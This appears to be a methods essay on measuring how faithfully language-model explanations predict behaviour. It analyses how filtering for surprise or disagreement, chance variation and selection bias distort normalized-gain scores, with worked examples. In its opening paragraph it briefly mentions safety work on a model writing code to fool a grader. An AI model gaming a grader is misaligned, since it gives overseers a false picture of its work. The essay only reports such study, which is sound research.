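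In Anthropic's summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers call the test a proxy and note that most of its behaviours are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Anthropic's safety reports use the tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, someone who is apparently the co-author Samuel Marks notes that the labels come from edits to prompts, so every behaviour in the set depends on something a person can see and change in the input. This favours methods that look only at inputs and outputs. He still thought the tools could plausibly have helped, so he lowered his opinion of them.

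### What changed without the filters

The researchers repeated the tests on the full sets of claims to check whether the quality filters had produced their results. On all 4,433 Gemma claims, AUROC was a few points lower, and the tools again gave no uplift.

The comparison between the trained models and Opus 4.8 did change. The researchers had trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to judge claims about their own behaviour, while Opus 4.8 read the same conversations without special training. The table shows each trained model's AUROC minus that of Opus, with the range of statistical uncertainty.

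| Trained model | Filtered claims | Unfiltered claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001 (−0.021 to +0.020) | +0.015 (+0.002 to +0.027) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.013 (−0.009 to +0.035) | +0.033 (+0.021 to +0.044) |

The trained models tied with Opus on the filtered claims and were slightly ahead on the unfiltered ones. Sample size could explain some of this difference, because the unfiltered sets are about three times as large and can detect a smaller lead. But the lead came mostly from claims with vague mechanisms, which the first filter removes. On those claims, Qwen3-8B scored 0.848 against 0.822 for Opus, and Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.852 against 0.811. This is probably because a reader can't tell from one conversation which names a model prefers for its characters, while a model trained on tens of thousands of examples can learn such habits. Filtering for clear mechanisms therefore left much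 of what the models had learned in training out of the test.

The advantage probably doesn't come from self-knowledge. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about each other, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

The word "unfiltered" is also misleading. Every claim in the larger sets came from a behaviour that Opus had rated at least 3 for unexpectedness and that occurred in at least 30% of responses. The investigation behind each claim had scored at least 8, and the claim's effect was outside the discarded middle. For Gemma, fewer than a third of the prompts contributed any claims. The comparison therefore tests the quality filters but not the screen for surprise. To test the screen, the researchers could have investigated a random sample of the prompts that Opus rated 1 or 2. At $1.90 each, 1,000 investigations would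 cost about $1,900.

### Explanations that helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones

The researchers also asked the task models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour, and gave the explanations to five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. These explanations did not improve the simulators' accuracy. The researchers then trained both models to write reports like those from the investigations, with causes, supporting experiments and rejected hypotheses. The reports helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

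The researchers attribute this to confident, specific statements that were often wrong. A test with planted opinions supports their account. The trained model cited a user's stated opinion as the cause 84% of the time when it had changed Qwen3-8B's answer, and 82% of the time when it had made no difference. Such explanations may still improve a weak simulator's predictions, but a strong simulator has more correct predictions for them to overturn. A study with a single simulator could therefore have reported either a benefit or a harm, depending on the simulator.

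### The conflict with Mayne and colleagues

Mayne and colleagues did not screen for surprising behaviour, and found that explanations helped for all 18 of their models. Explanations from one of these, Qwen3-8B, raised accuracy by 8.1 points, for an NSG of 29%. In CHIVE, the same model's untrained explanations gave no uplift. Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering only in the first study, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Gemma models gained as much without reasoning. Stronger simulators don't explain the conflict either, since CHIVE's weak simulators gained nothing from the untrained explanations.

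The surprise screen could be responsible. A model may have little to report about its odd behaviours, because many of them are habits or mistakes rather than reasoned decisions. In another CHIVE investigation, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. In its chain of thought, the model mentioned the show's popularity, but when the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. If the screen favours such cases, explanations will do worse on the screened set than on ordinary behaviour.

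There is some evidence that other differences between CHIVE and the main experiment of Mayne and colleagues also matter. The records in that experiment had a fixed set of features, so an explanation only had to indicate which of them mattered. CHIVE's conversations can be long and messy, and an explanation may be right about one cause without addressing the edit in the claim. Mayne and colleagues also tested BBQ, a set of written questions about social stereotypes, again without a surprise screen. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment, so most of the benefit can disappear without selection for surprise. The use of written questions doesn't explain this drop by itself, because Hong and Roth found large gains on StrategyQA, which also uses them. The subject may matter more, since the dilemmas about self-driving cars also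 had a low NSG.

The mix of labels may also contribute. In the main experiment, explanations helped largely by making simulators predict fewer changes, which raises accuracy most when most answers stay the same. CHIVE has about as many edits with a large effect as with little or none, so a general shift towards predicting "no change" does little to improve accuracy there, as the natural-language autoencoder's results showed.

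CHIVE's main result concerns the output of tools that read activations, so it does not contradict a finding about explanations that models write themselves. Only the smaller experiment with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B contradicts that finding.

The CHIVE researchers suggest the difference in tasks as a possible explanation, but that difference includes both the open-ended prompts and the unusual behaviour. The BBQ result makes the material a better-supported cause than the screen, though neither study varied one while holding the other fixed. A researcher could do this with little extra work by having Opus rate how unexpected each original answer in Mayne and colleagues' data is, then comparing the gain for high and low ratings.

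## How filtering changes the baseline, the gain and its sign

The CHIVE researchers compared scores with and without their quality filters, but not with and without the screen for surprise, and Hase and Potts reported no unfiltered comparison. We therefore don't know how much selecting for surprise changes the score, but part of the effect can be worked out by arithmetic. The calculations below use invented rates except where a source supplies them. They show how the score would change under those rates, not how real filters behave.

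### Four outcomes for each item

The simulator predicts each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it, so every item has one of four outcomes. If the simulator is right both times or wrong both times, the item doesn't affect the gain. Hase and Potts call an explanation actively helpful if the prediction goes from wrong to right, and actively harmful if it goes from right to wrong.

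Besides the baseline error rate, e, two rates are enough to describe the result. The helpful rate, h, is the share of the wrong baseline predictions that the explanation corrects. The harmful rate, m, is the share of the right predictions that the explanation spoils. Corrected predictions then make up e × h of the whole set and spoiled ones (1 − e) × m, so

gain = e × h − (1 − e) × m

and dividing by e gives

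NSG = h − m × (1 − e) ÷ e

Suppose the candidate pool (all the items before filtering) has 1,000 questions. The simulator gets 200 wrong without explanations, so e is 0.2. If h is 0.4, explanations correct 80 of those 200. If m is 0.05, they spoil 40 of the 800 it got right. The net improvement is 40 predictions, which is a gain of 4 points and an NSG of 20%. The harmful rate is only an eighth of the helpful rate, but it cancels half the benefit because there are four times as many right predictions to spoil as wrong ones to correct.

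Researchers in other fields have split before-and-after scores in the same way. Walstad and Wagner (2016), in *The disaggregation of value-added test scores to assess learning outcomes*, split the scores of economics students tested before and after a course, and warned that a difference score mixes positive and negative learning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derived an equivalent equation for language models that review and revise their own answers.

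### A filter that only removes easy items

Now suppose the researcher keeps all 200 questions that the simulator got wrong and discards 667 of the other 800 at random. The set shrinks to 333 questions and e rises to 0.6, while h and m stay the same. The same explanations still correct 80 predictions but spoil only about 7, because filtering removed most of the predictions they would have spoiled. The gain rises from 4 points to 22, and NSG from 20% to 37%.

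The same explanations, with h = 0.4 and m = 0.05 throughout, score as follows at other error rates.

| Baseline error rate (e) | Gain | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The gain changes sign at e = m ÷ (h + m), or about 0.11 here, where the explanations correct as many predictions as they spoil. A researcher whose simulator has a baseline accuracy above 89% would conclude that these explanations mislead, while a colleague who used a filtered set would conclude that they help a great deal, even though both computed their scores correctly.

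At e = 1, the set contains no right predictions for explanations to turn wrong. The score would be 40% whether the harmful rate was 0, 5% or 50%. The score also cannot fall below zero, however misleading the explanations are on other questions. For example, Gemma 3 12B's explanations had an NSG of −30% on the dilemmas about self-driving cars, but the worst possible score would be zero if the set included only the dilemmas that a simulator got wrong at baseline. Walstad and Wagner recommend positive learning alone as the measure of improvement, which is reasonable for a course that rarely makes students forget things, but someone who wants to rely on explanations for oversight also needs to know how often they turn right predictions wrong.

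Error rates near 1 occur in practice. The harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, consists of questions that two simple programs failed to answer correctly. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018) reports that those programs scored 1% and 2% on the harder part, against 74% and 78% on the easier part. They scored above zero on the harder part only because they sometimes picked several tied answers and received partial credit. Another program, which searched a different body of text, scored 20% on the harder part, so the extreme error rate applies mainly to the models used for filtering.

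A higher error rate has a statistical advantage because, as Mayne and colleagues note, NSG becomes noisier as its denominator shrinks. With 1,000 independent items and the rates in the table, the standard error of NSG is about 9 percentage points at e = 0.1 and about 2 at e = 0.6. The filtered score is therefore much more precise, but it applies to a different set of questions.

### Sign changes in measured results

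Self-correction experiments by Yang and colleagues provide measured rates for the equation. A model answers a question, then sees it again and may revise its answer. The second look stands in for the explanation, and the first answer for the baseline prediction. On GSM8k, a set of math problems, GPT-4 Turbo got 6.4% of its first answers wrong. It corrected 23.9% of those but changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. Llama3-8B-Instruct changed more of its right answers to wrong ones (8.3%), but it started with an error rate of 29% and corrected 44.9% of its errors, so its accuracy rose by 7.1 points.

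If a filter raised GPT-4 Turbo's error rate to 30% and left its two other rates unchanged, revision would add 4.9 points instead of subtracting 1.5. The 4.9-point gain is an extrapolation, because problems that are harder for GPT-4 Turbo to solve may also be harder for it to correct.

In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, self-correction by five models made 342 right answers wrong and fixed 233 wrong ones. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The paper attributes the smaller loss on hard questions to there being fewer right answers to spoil and more errors to fix, which is the effect of e in the equation. The three totals don't show whether h and m also changed with difficulty.

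For explanations, the closest observation comes from *Would this change your answer?*, where trained explanations helped weak simulators and hurt strong ones. If errors in those explanations mislead strong simulators more often, strong simulators have a higher m. A lower e would be enough by itself to reverse the sign. With h = 0.2 and m = 0.1 for both simulators, the explanations would add 3.5 points for a simulator that is wrong 45% of the time and subtract 2.5 points for one that is wrong 25% of the time. The researchers also note that weak simulators may not use a mostly correct explanation, which would lower their h. Publishing h and m for each simulator would distinguish these possibilities.

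### Why dividing by e is not enough

Dividing the gain by e reduces the helpful part of the score to h. The harmful part still depends on e, because the number of predictions an explanation can make wrong depends on how many were right, while the formula divides by how many were wrong. NSG is independent of e only if explanations never make a right prediction wrong.

A published NSG therefore doesn't determine what the score would be on a filtered set. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues report a baseline accuracy of 71.2% and an NSG of 35.6%. Explanations could produce that NSG by correcting 35.6% of wrong predictions and spoiling no right ones, or by correcting about 60% of wrong predictions and spoiling 10% of right ones. If a filter then raised the baseline error rate e to 0.6 without changing the correction or spoiling rate, NSG would stay at 35.6% in the first case and rise to about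 54% in the second, where the explanations do more damage.

For the same reason, filtering can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A's explanations have h = 0.4 and m = 0.05, while model B's have h = 0.3 and m = 0.01. B has the higher NSG at e = 0.2 (26% against 20%), but A has the higher NSG at e = 0.6 (37% against 29%). The order changes at an error rate of about 0.29, close to the average in the unfiltered study by Mayne and colleagues.

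Physics teachers met this problem long before anyone applied the formula to explanations. They compare courses by dividing the rise in a class's average test score by the largest possible rise, which is the same calculation as NSG. When Richard Hake introduced the measure in 1998, he argued that it was suitable because it did not correlate with students' starting scores. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) examined 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses and found that normalized gain favoured groups with high starting scores. They cite one earlier study that also found a positive correlation with starting scores and another that found a bias in the opposite direction. They also cite a study in which men appeared to learn more than women only when the researchers used normalized gain.

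With h and m fixed, a higher starting score lowers the normalized gain. Nissen and colleagues found the opposite, probably because h was not fixed. Students who start with more knowledge may learn a larger share of what they still lack. The items in a filtered explanation test can differ in a similar way.

### When the surviving items are harder to explain

So far we have assumed that the filter keeps every baseline error and removes right predictions at random. A real filter also changes which errors remain. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives each question its own probabilities of being corrected and of remaining right. If we apply this to explanations, h and m are averages over the questions in the set, so they change when the questions change.

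Suppose the pool is the same as before, with e = 0.2, h = 0.4 and m = 0.05, but the filter favours questions on which explanations seldom help. In the filtered set, e is 0.6 and h is 0.1. The gain is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04, the same as in the pool, but NSG is 0.07, about a third of its value in the pool. A reader who used this score to judge the model's explanations in general would underestimate them.

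Filtering reduces the harm term, m × (1 − e) ÷ e, which is subtracted from the score. It may also reduce h. NSG rises if h falls by less than the harm term does, and falls if h falls by more. In this example the harm term drops from 0.20 to 0.03, or by about 0.17, so NSG rises as long as h stays above 0.23.

The gain has a lower threshold than NSG. It rises whenever h is above 0.1, so when h is between 0.1 and 0.23, filtering raises the gain and lowers NSG. At h = 0.2, for example, the gain goes from 4 points to 10 while NSG drops from 20% to 17%. Two researchers using different formulas could therefore disagree about whether the same filter inflates or deflates the score.

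The helpful rate could also rise. If a filter found the questions on which reasoning is informative, as Hase and Potts intended, h might go from 0.4 to 0.6, which would raise NSG in the filtered set from 37% to 57%. The harmful rate may rise too, because the right predictions that remain after filtering may be lucky or uncertain and so easier to overturn. With m at 0.2 and h still at 0.4, NSG would be 27%. A researcher who knows only e can't tell which of these cases applies.

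### Always predicting the opposite

A disagreement filter keeps a question only if the simulator's own answer differs from the task model's. If the only possible answers are yes and no, the task model must have answered no whenever the simulator would answer yes. A simulator that always predicts the opposite of its own answer would therefore score 100% without reading the explanation or even the original question.

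The rule is weaker in a mixed set. If 1,790 of 2,000 questions are disagreements, it scores about 90%, and if only 800 are, it scores 40%. It is also weaker when questions have more options. With four options, knowing that the simulator's own answer is wrong leaves three, so a guess is right a third of the time.

A simulator can benefit from the filtering rule without being told about it, as long as something makes it abandon its own answer. An explanation might do this by being confusing or containing an obvious mistake, even if it gave no information about how the task model would handle the new question. In a pure disagreement set, every prediction that moves away from the simulator's own answer is correct, so the explanation looks faithful.

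Even a small effect of this kind could matter. On two datasets, Hase and Potts found that chains of thought added 1.5 points before training, with a typical baseline near 73%. If those sets had consisted entirely of disagreements, the whole gain could have come from chains of thought that made the simulator abandon its answer on one in eighteen of its baseline errors. There is no evidence that this happened, and the chains of thought may have been informative, but we can't tell which from the gain alone.

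Yang and colleagues tested how Llama3-8B-Instruct changed its answers to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, when it was told to look for errors but given no new information. Compared with simply asking the question again, this prompt raised the share of wrong answers that the model corrected from 29.8% to 62.3%, but lowered the share of right answers that it kept from 86.0% to 54.6%. A researcher who had kept only the questions the model first got wrong would have seen the success rate double. The model's first answers were correct on 62.3% of all the questions, so the equation gives an accuracy of about 57% after it looked for errors, compared with 65% after it simply answered again.

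Telling the model to find errors made it change far more answers, with little improvement in choosing which ones to change. It changed wrong answers 16 points more often than right ones when the researchers simply asked again, and 17 points more often when they told it to find errors.

If an explanation contains no information and only makes the simulator reverse a random share d of its baseline predictions, h and m both equal d. The gain is then d × (2e − 1), which is positive whenever e is above one half. With d = 0.3, the gain is −18 points at e = 0.2, +6 at e = 0.6 and +30 at e = 1. On two-answer questions, a positive gain is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness once filtering has pushed the baseline below 50%.

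A simulator that may decline to answer creates a related problem. In one condition, the weaker judge used by Hong and Roth had a baseline of 41% on yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from chance. The judge first decided whether the material allowed an inference, and the researchers reported how often it guessed separately from how often its guesses were right, so the baseline probably includes questions it declined to answer. If an explanation only led such a judge to guess, the judge would get about half of those questions right.

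### The simulator's own answer and its baseline prediction

The opposite-answer rule changes if the researcher filters on the simulator's baseline prediction of the task model's answer instead of on the simulator's own answer to the question. The table compares the two filters for two-answer questions, assuming that the set contains no other items and that both models repeat their answers exactly.

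| | Filter on the simulator's own answer | Filter on its baseline prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher keeps a question if | The simulator's own answer differs from the task model's | The simulator wrongly predicts the task model's answer without the explanation |
| Baseline error rate | The share of questions on which the simulator predicts its own answer | 1 |
| Harm from explanations | Visible where the baseline prediction was right | Invisible |
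| Rule that scores 100% | Predict the opposite of its own answer | Predict the opposite of its baseline prediction |

Hase and Potts say they filtered on the simulator's own answer. A set filtered this way can still have a high baseline, so it can also reveal some harm. If the simulator correctly predicts a mistake and a persuasive chain of thought then leads the simulator back to its own answer, the prediction becomes wrong and m rises.

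But explanations that only cast doubt on the simulator's own answer do no visible harm in this set. They can correct a prediction that matched that answer, and they don't change one that already differed. In the full pool, the same doubt would turn correct predictions into wrong ones on the many questions where the two models agree.

Filtering on the baseline prediction keeps exactly the items that an explanation could correct, so the filtered set can't show whether explanations also cause errors. The gain and the NSG then both equal h for the selected errors. If the simulator's predictions vary between runs, it will get some of these items right when it predicts again without an explanation. The error rate on the second run will then be below 1, and an explanation could turn the few right predictions into wrong ones.

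## When random variation passes for surprise

A language model can answer the same question differently on two runs. A filter that selects questions the simulator predicted wrongly will therefore include some that it got wrong only on that run. The simulator will get many of these right on the next run, whether or not it has read an explanation.

### Regression to the mean

Francis Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with their parents' average height in *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886). The children of unusually tall or short parents were, on average, only two-thirds as far from the general average as their parents. If the parents were three inches above average, their children would be about two inches above it. Galton thought this was because children also inherit from more distant ancestors, whose heights average out.

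But the pattern also held in reverse. Unusually tall people had parents who were closer to average height than they were. Galton explained that people of middling height are so numerous that a very tall man is more likely to be the unusually tall son of average parents than the typical son of very tall ones. The same reasoning applies to test questions. If a pool contains many easy questions, some of the questions a simulator misses will be easy ones it missed by chance.

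Statisticians call this regression to the mean. According to *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for epidemiologists, the effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when researchers follow up only a group chosen by its first measurement. Adversarial filtering chooses its items this way.

### A simulator that misses by chance

Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions. Without an explanation, the simulator predicts the task model's answer correctly 90% of the time on half of them and 50% of the time on the other half. The researcher runs the simulator once and keeps every question it gets wrong.

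| | Easier questions | Harder questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on the first run, so kept | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Right on a second run | 45 | 125 | 170 |

On the second run the simulator gets 170 of the 300 right, or 57%, although it has learned nothing in between. Now suppose it is given an explanation with no content before the second run. If the researcher reuses the first run as the baseline, accuracy appears to rise from 0 to 57%. The NSG is also 57%, well above the 11% to 37% that Mayne and colleagues found for real explanations. If the researcher instead takes the baseline from a new run without the explanation, the baseline is also 57% and the gain is zero.

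A helpful explanation would look far more helpful than it is. If it raises accuracy on the harder questions from 50% to 70% and has no effect on the others, the gain in the full pool is 10 points. In the filtered set, accuracy with the explanation is 73%, which is a gain of 17 points over a fresh baseline and 73 points over the reused one.

Taking the majority of three predictions doesn't solve the problem. It reduces the simulator's error rate on the easier questions from 10% to 2.8%, but on the harder ones, where each prediction is as likely to be wrong as right, the error rate stays at 50% however many predictions are taken. The filter would keep 14 easier questions and 250 harder ones, and an empty explanation would still appear to raise accuracy from 0 to about 53%.

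A fresh baseline corrects the gain but not the helpful and harmful rates. In the example, the simulator is wrong on 130 of the 300 kept questions in the fresh baseline run. If it then predicts again with the empty explanation, it will get about 67 of those right by chance and about 67 of the other 170 wrong. The empty explanation therefore has a helpful rate of 52% and a harmful rate of 39%. Anyone who publishes these rates should also publish the rates from two runs without any explanation, so readers can see how much is chance.

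### An invisible group rating and a second ImageNet

Psychologists have run an experiment similar to the one with the empty explanation. Earlier studies had asked people to rate the attractiveness of faces, shown them a group's rating, and asked them to rate the faces again later. People's second ratings moved towards the group's, which the researchers took as conformity. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology*, repeated the procedure with 13 students and 280 faces but never showed any group rating. They told the students the group rating was on the screen but they would not be able to see it.

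The usual analysis still found strong conformity (p < 0.001). The computer had set each hidden group rating a few points above or below the student's own. Because the scale ran from 1 to 8, a face that the student rated very high was more likely to get a lower group rating. High ratings also tend to fall when students rate the same face again. When Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating, the estimated effect of the group rating fell from 0.082 to 0.005, which was indistinguishable from zero.

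The closest precedent in machine learning concerns ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Researchers built a second version, ImageNet-v2, to check whether image classifiers did as well on new pictures, and accuracy dropped by 11% to 14%. They had tried to make the new pictures as easy as the old ones by matching the two sets on selection frequency, the share of human annotators who agree that a label fits a picture. They estimated this share from about 10 annotators per picture.

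Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that this matching was biased. The candidate pictures came from Flickr, and many of them probably fitted their labels less well than ImageNet's did. A Flickr picture with a high measured selection frequency was therefore more likely to have been given, by chance, annotators who accepted its label. The new pictures' average selection frequency was 2 points higher than the old ones' in the original measurements, but about 5 points lower when Engstrom and colleagues measured both sets again with 40 annotators per picture. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

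They compare the problem to choosing coins. If someone flips many fair coins ten times each and keeps those that land heads every time, the recorded flips look exactly like those of a two-headed coin. Analyzing the same flips further can't reveal the difference, but flipping the coins again will.

Measuring more carefully before selection reduces the bias without removing it. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, the selected set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool:

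share that still resembles the pool = (α + β) ÷ (n + α + β)

Here n is the number of annotators per picture, and α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. When α and β are both 2, the share is 29% for 10 annotators and 9% for 40.

### Stray answers from the task model

The task model's answers vary too. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate questions, each with two possible answers. On 100 of them, the task model always disagrees with the filter model. On the other 900 it normally agrees, but 10% of the time it gives the opposite answer, which we call a stray answer.

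If the researcher samples each answer once, the filter keeps the 100 true disagreements and 90 stray answers. Of the 190 items, 47% are noise. If the researcher takes the majority of three answers, a false disagreement requires at least two stray answers out of three, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The filter then keeps about 25 false disagreements along with the 100 true ones, so about 20% of the set is noise.

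No explanation lets a simulator predict a stray answer, because the task model writes the explanation when it answers the original question, while the stray answer comes from a random choice when it answers the counterfactual question. At best, the explanation can show that the model is nearly undecided. Mayne and colleagues note that a perfectly faithful model should report such uncertainty, but that they never saw a model do so. Even a report of uncertainty would not help a simulator that has to name a single answer, since its best prediction is still the usual one.

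The table shows the best possible scores in this example when the researcher samples each answer once. The scores assume that the simulator predicts the filter model's answer when it has no explanation and always predicts the task model's usual answer when it has a perfect one.

| | Full pool | Filtered set, same answers reused | Filtered set, new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 81% | 0% | 43% |
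| Accuracy with a perfect explanation | 91% | 53% | 95% |
| Gain (points) | 10 | 53 | 53 |
| NSG | 53% | 53% | 92% |

When the researcher scores predictions against the same answers that got the items into the test set, even a perfect explanation reaches only 53% accuracy. A reader could easily mistake the other 47% for unfaithfulness. Using the majority of the same three answers both to select items and to score predictions raises the limit to about 80%. Scoring against new answers raises it further, because most items that got an unusual answer the first time get the usual one when sampled again.

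Chance errors by the simulator can therefore make an empty explanation look good, while stray answers from the task model can make a perfect explanation look bad. A real test may contain both, and we can't tell from the final score which had the larger effect.

### Ten chances to disagree

A false disagreement becomes more likely when the researcher keeps trying variants of a question until the models disagree. Hase and Potts allowed up to ten variants per question. Suppose the two models really agree on every variant, but each variant has a 2.8% chance of showing a false disagreement even after a majority vote. The chance of at least one false disagreement in ten variants is 1 − 0.972¹⁰, or about 25%. If each variant used a single answer instead of a majority vote, with a 10% chance of a stray answer, the chance would be 65%.

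The damage is greatest when real disagreements are rare. If 20% of variants produce a real disagreement and the false rate among the rest is 2.8%, about 10% of the kept variants are noise. If only 5% produce one, noise makes up 35%, and at 1% it makes up 73%. Of the datasets that Hase and Potts used, MMLU is probably the most exposed, because it had few disagreements and relied on single answers from the task model.

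Hase and Potts measured less noise on MMLU's original questions than in these examples. Two samples from the same model differed 4% of the time for gpt-oss-120b and 2.1% of the time for Qwen3-235B-A22B. But an average of 4% can arise in different ways. Every question might have a 2% chance of a stray answer, and a majority of three would then reduce that chance to about 0.1%. Or the model might split evenly between two answers on 8% of the questions and always give the same answer on the rest, and then voting would not help at all. If the variants behaved like this second case, about a third of searches would find an unstable disagreement within ten attempts, with or without voting. Distinguishing the two cases requires repeated answers to each question.

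Some evidence from another task suggests that instability is concentrated in a few questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested how consistently language models judge other models' answers. With sampling randomness at its minimum, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions, including one with a flip rate of 50%.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Some noise remained at that experiment's lowest temperature setting, zero, even though a model should then always choose its most probable next word. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *The Coin Flip Judge?* attributes the remaining flips to small rounding differences and to how providers batch requests. Hase and Potts also got different answers from their simulator at temperature zero.

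Even if the simulator's answers were perfectly repeatable, adding an explanation would change the prompt, and any extra text might tip a nearly undecided prediction the other way. Repeating the baseline at temperature zero would give the same wrong answers, and an uninformative explanation would still appear to correct some of them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the format of a prompt or the order of its examples affected results. A better control is to measure the gain from text of similar length and style that contains no information about the task model.

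### What published tests do about noise

Hase and Potts probably scored predictions against new answers, not the ones used for filtering, because they describe running the task model on both questions as a separate step after writing and filtering the variants. Their filter also used the simulator's own answer to the question instead of its baseline prediction, so the jump from 0 to 57% could not have occurred in that form.

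CHIVE samples 30 responses per prompt, so chance variation is unlikely to pass for a real effect. Chance variation is largest for a behaviour that occurs half the time. Even then, an edit with no effect would appear to change the rate by 50 percentage points, the minimum for a true claim, only about once in 7,000 tries. With 10 responses per prompt, the number the researchers used for their training data, this would happen about once in 25 tries.

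CHIVE doesn't fully separate selection from measurement. According to *Would this change your answer?*, the responses that the filter model screens also supply the baseline rate for every edit. Suppose a behaviour's true rate is 25%. It has about a one in three chance of reaching the 30% cutoff in a sample of 30, and when it does, its measured rate will be about 9 points too high on average. An edit with no effect will then seem to reduce the behaviour by about 9 points. That error is far too small to make a claim count as true, but it could push some false claims over their 15-point limit, and the researchers would then discard them.

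CHIVE's second quality filter, which repeats each edit, catches a kind of instability that repeated sampling can miss. In some stories, a small change in the prompt's wording changed the main character's name from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. Each wording might produce the same name every time, so 30 responses to one prompt would look stable, but a reader could not predict the change.

Mayne and colleagues sampled each answer only once, but they did not filter for surprise, so stray answers were no more common in their test set than in the data it came from.

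### Separate draws for selection and scoring

To correct for this, the researcher first collects several answers to each candidate question from the task model and, if the simulator is also the filter model, several baseline predictions. These samples show on which questions the answers and predictions consistently disagree, and on which the disagreement is close to random.

The researcher then selects items using only these draws and a rule fixed in advance, such as a disagreement in at least four of five runs. A stricter rule reduces noise but also excludes questions on which the task model's answers are truly split, so the published description of the test should state the rule.

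Finally, the researcher scores the selected items using new answers from the task model, new baseline predictions and new predictions made with the explanation. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) similarly advises researchers who study people to choose subjects using one baseline measurement and to use another for the analysis. It recommends taking the two on different occasions so that they are less likely to share errors. With language models, the researcher should also check that the software isn't returning a stored copy of the earlier response.

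Rescoring adds relatively few calls to the task model because only the selected items need new answers. In the example with 1,000 candidates, generating three answers per candidate takes 3,000 calls. Scoring the 125 selected items on three new answers each adds 375.

Some of the selected items will no longer show a disagreement on the new draws. Removing them would mean selecting on the scoring data, which would bring the bias back. A researcher who wants to confirm the disagreements before scoring the items needs a third set of draws to score them on.

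Fresh draws don't make the filtered set representative of the pool. In the noisy-simulator example, the fresh baseline was 57% in the filtered set and 70% in the pool, because five-sixths of the selected questions came from the harder half.

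## Which disagreements survive, and what the score then measures

Even after the researcher screens out stray answers, so that every remaining disagreement would recur on new draws, the kept questions still differ from the pool. The task model and the filter model can disagree because one of them is wrong, the wording is ambiguous, or one of them has an unusual preference. Keeping only disagreements changes how common each cause is. It also makes the causes correlated, even if they are independent in the pool.

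### Selection through a common effect

Epidemiologists know this problem from hospital records. Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, pointed out that two unrelated diseases can seem related in a study of only hospital patients, because both diseases bring people to hospital. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, found the same structure behind many other biases. In each case, selecting on something that has two causes creates a link between those causes. They call this conditioning on a common effect, and it is usually called collider bias for short.

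In one of their examples, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease, but carriers are as likely to smoke as other people. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to be smokers, because something else must have caused their disease. If the variant and smoking were the only causes, every patient without the variant would be a smoker.

A disagreement set comes close to this extreme. If a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and the models disagree, exactly one model is wrong. So whenever the filter model is wrong in the disagreement set, the task model is right, whereas in the pool the two models' mistakes may be unrelated.

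### Which model made the mistake

For example, a task model might answer 90% of 1,000 such questions correctly, and a filter model 70%. We assume for now that their errors are independent.

| | Filter model right | Filter model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task model right | 630, discarded | 270, kept |
| Task model wrong | 70, kept | 30, discarded |

The filter keeps 340 questions, and the task model is wrong on 70 of them, or 21%. If a is the task model's accuracy and f is the filter model's, the general formula is

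share of kept questions the task model gets wrong = (1 − a)f ÷ [(1 − a)f + a(1 − f)]

With the same task model and better filter models, the results are as follows.

| Filter model's accuracy | Only the task model wrong | Only the filter model wrong | Questions kept | Task model wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 270 | 340 | 21% |
| 85% | 85 | 135 | 220 | 39% |
| 95% | 95 | 45 | 140 | 68% |

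The task model is wrong on 10% of the pool throughout. Only the filter model has changed.

This can produce false findings about the task model. Suppose the filter model is 70% accurate on long questions and 95% accurate on short ones, while the task model is 90% accurate on both. In the disagreement set, the task model is wrong on 21% of the long questions and 68% of the short ones. A researcher who saw only that set would conclude that the task model handles long questions much better. If the task model's explanations are more useful when its answers are right, they would also seem to work better on long questions.

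### Conveying knowledge or revealing mistakes

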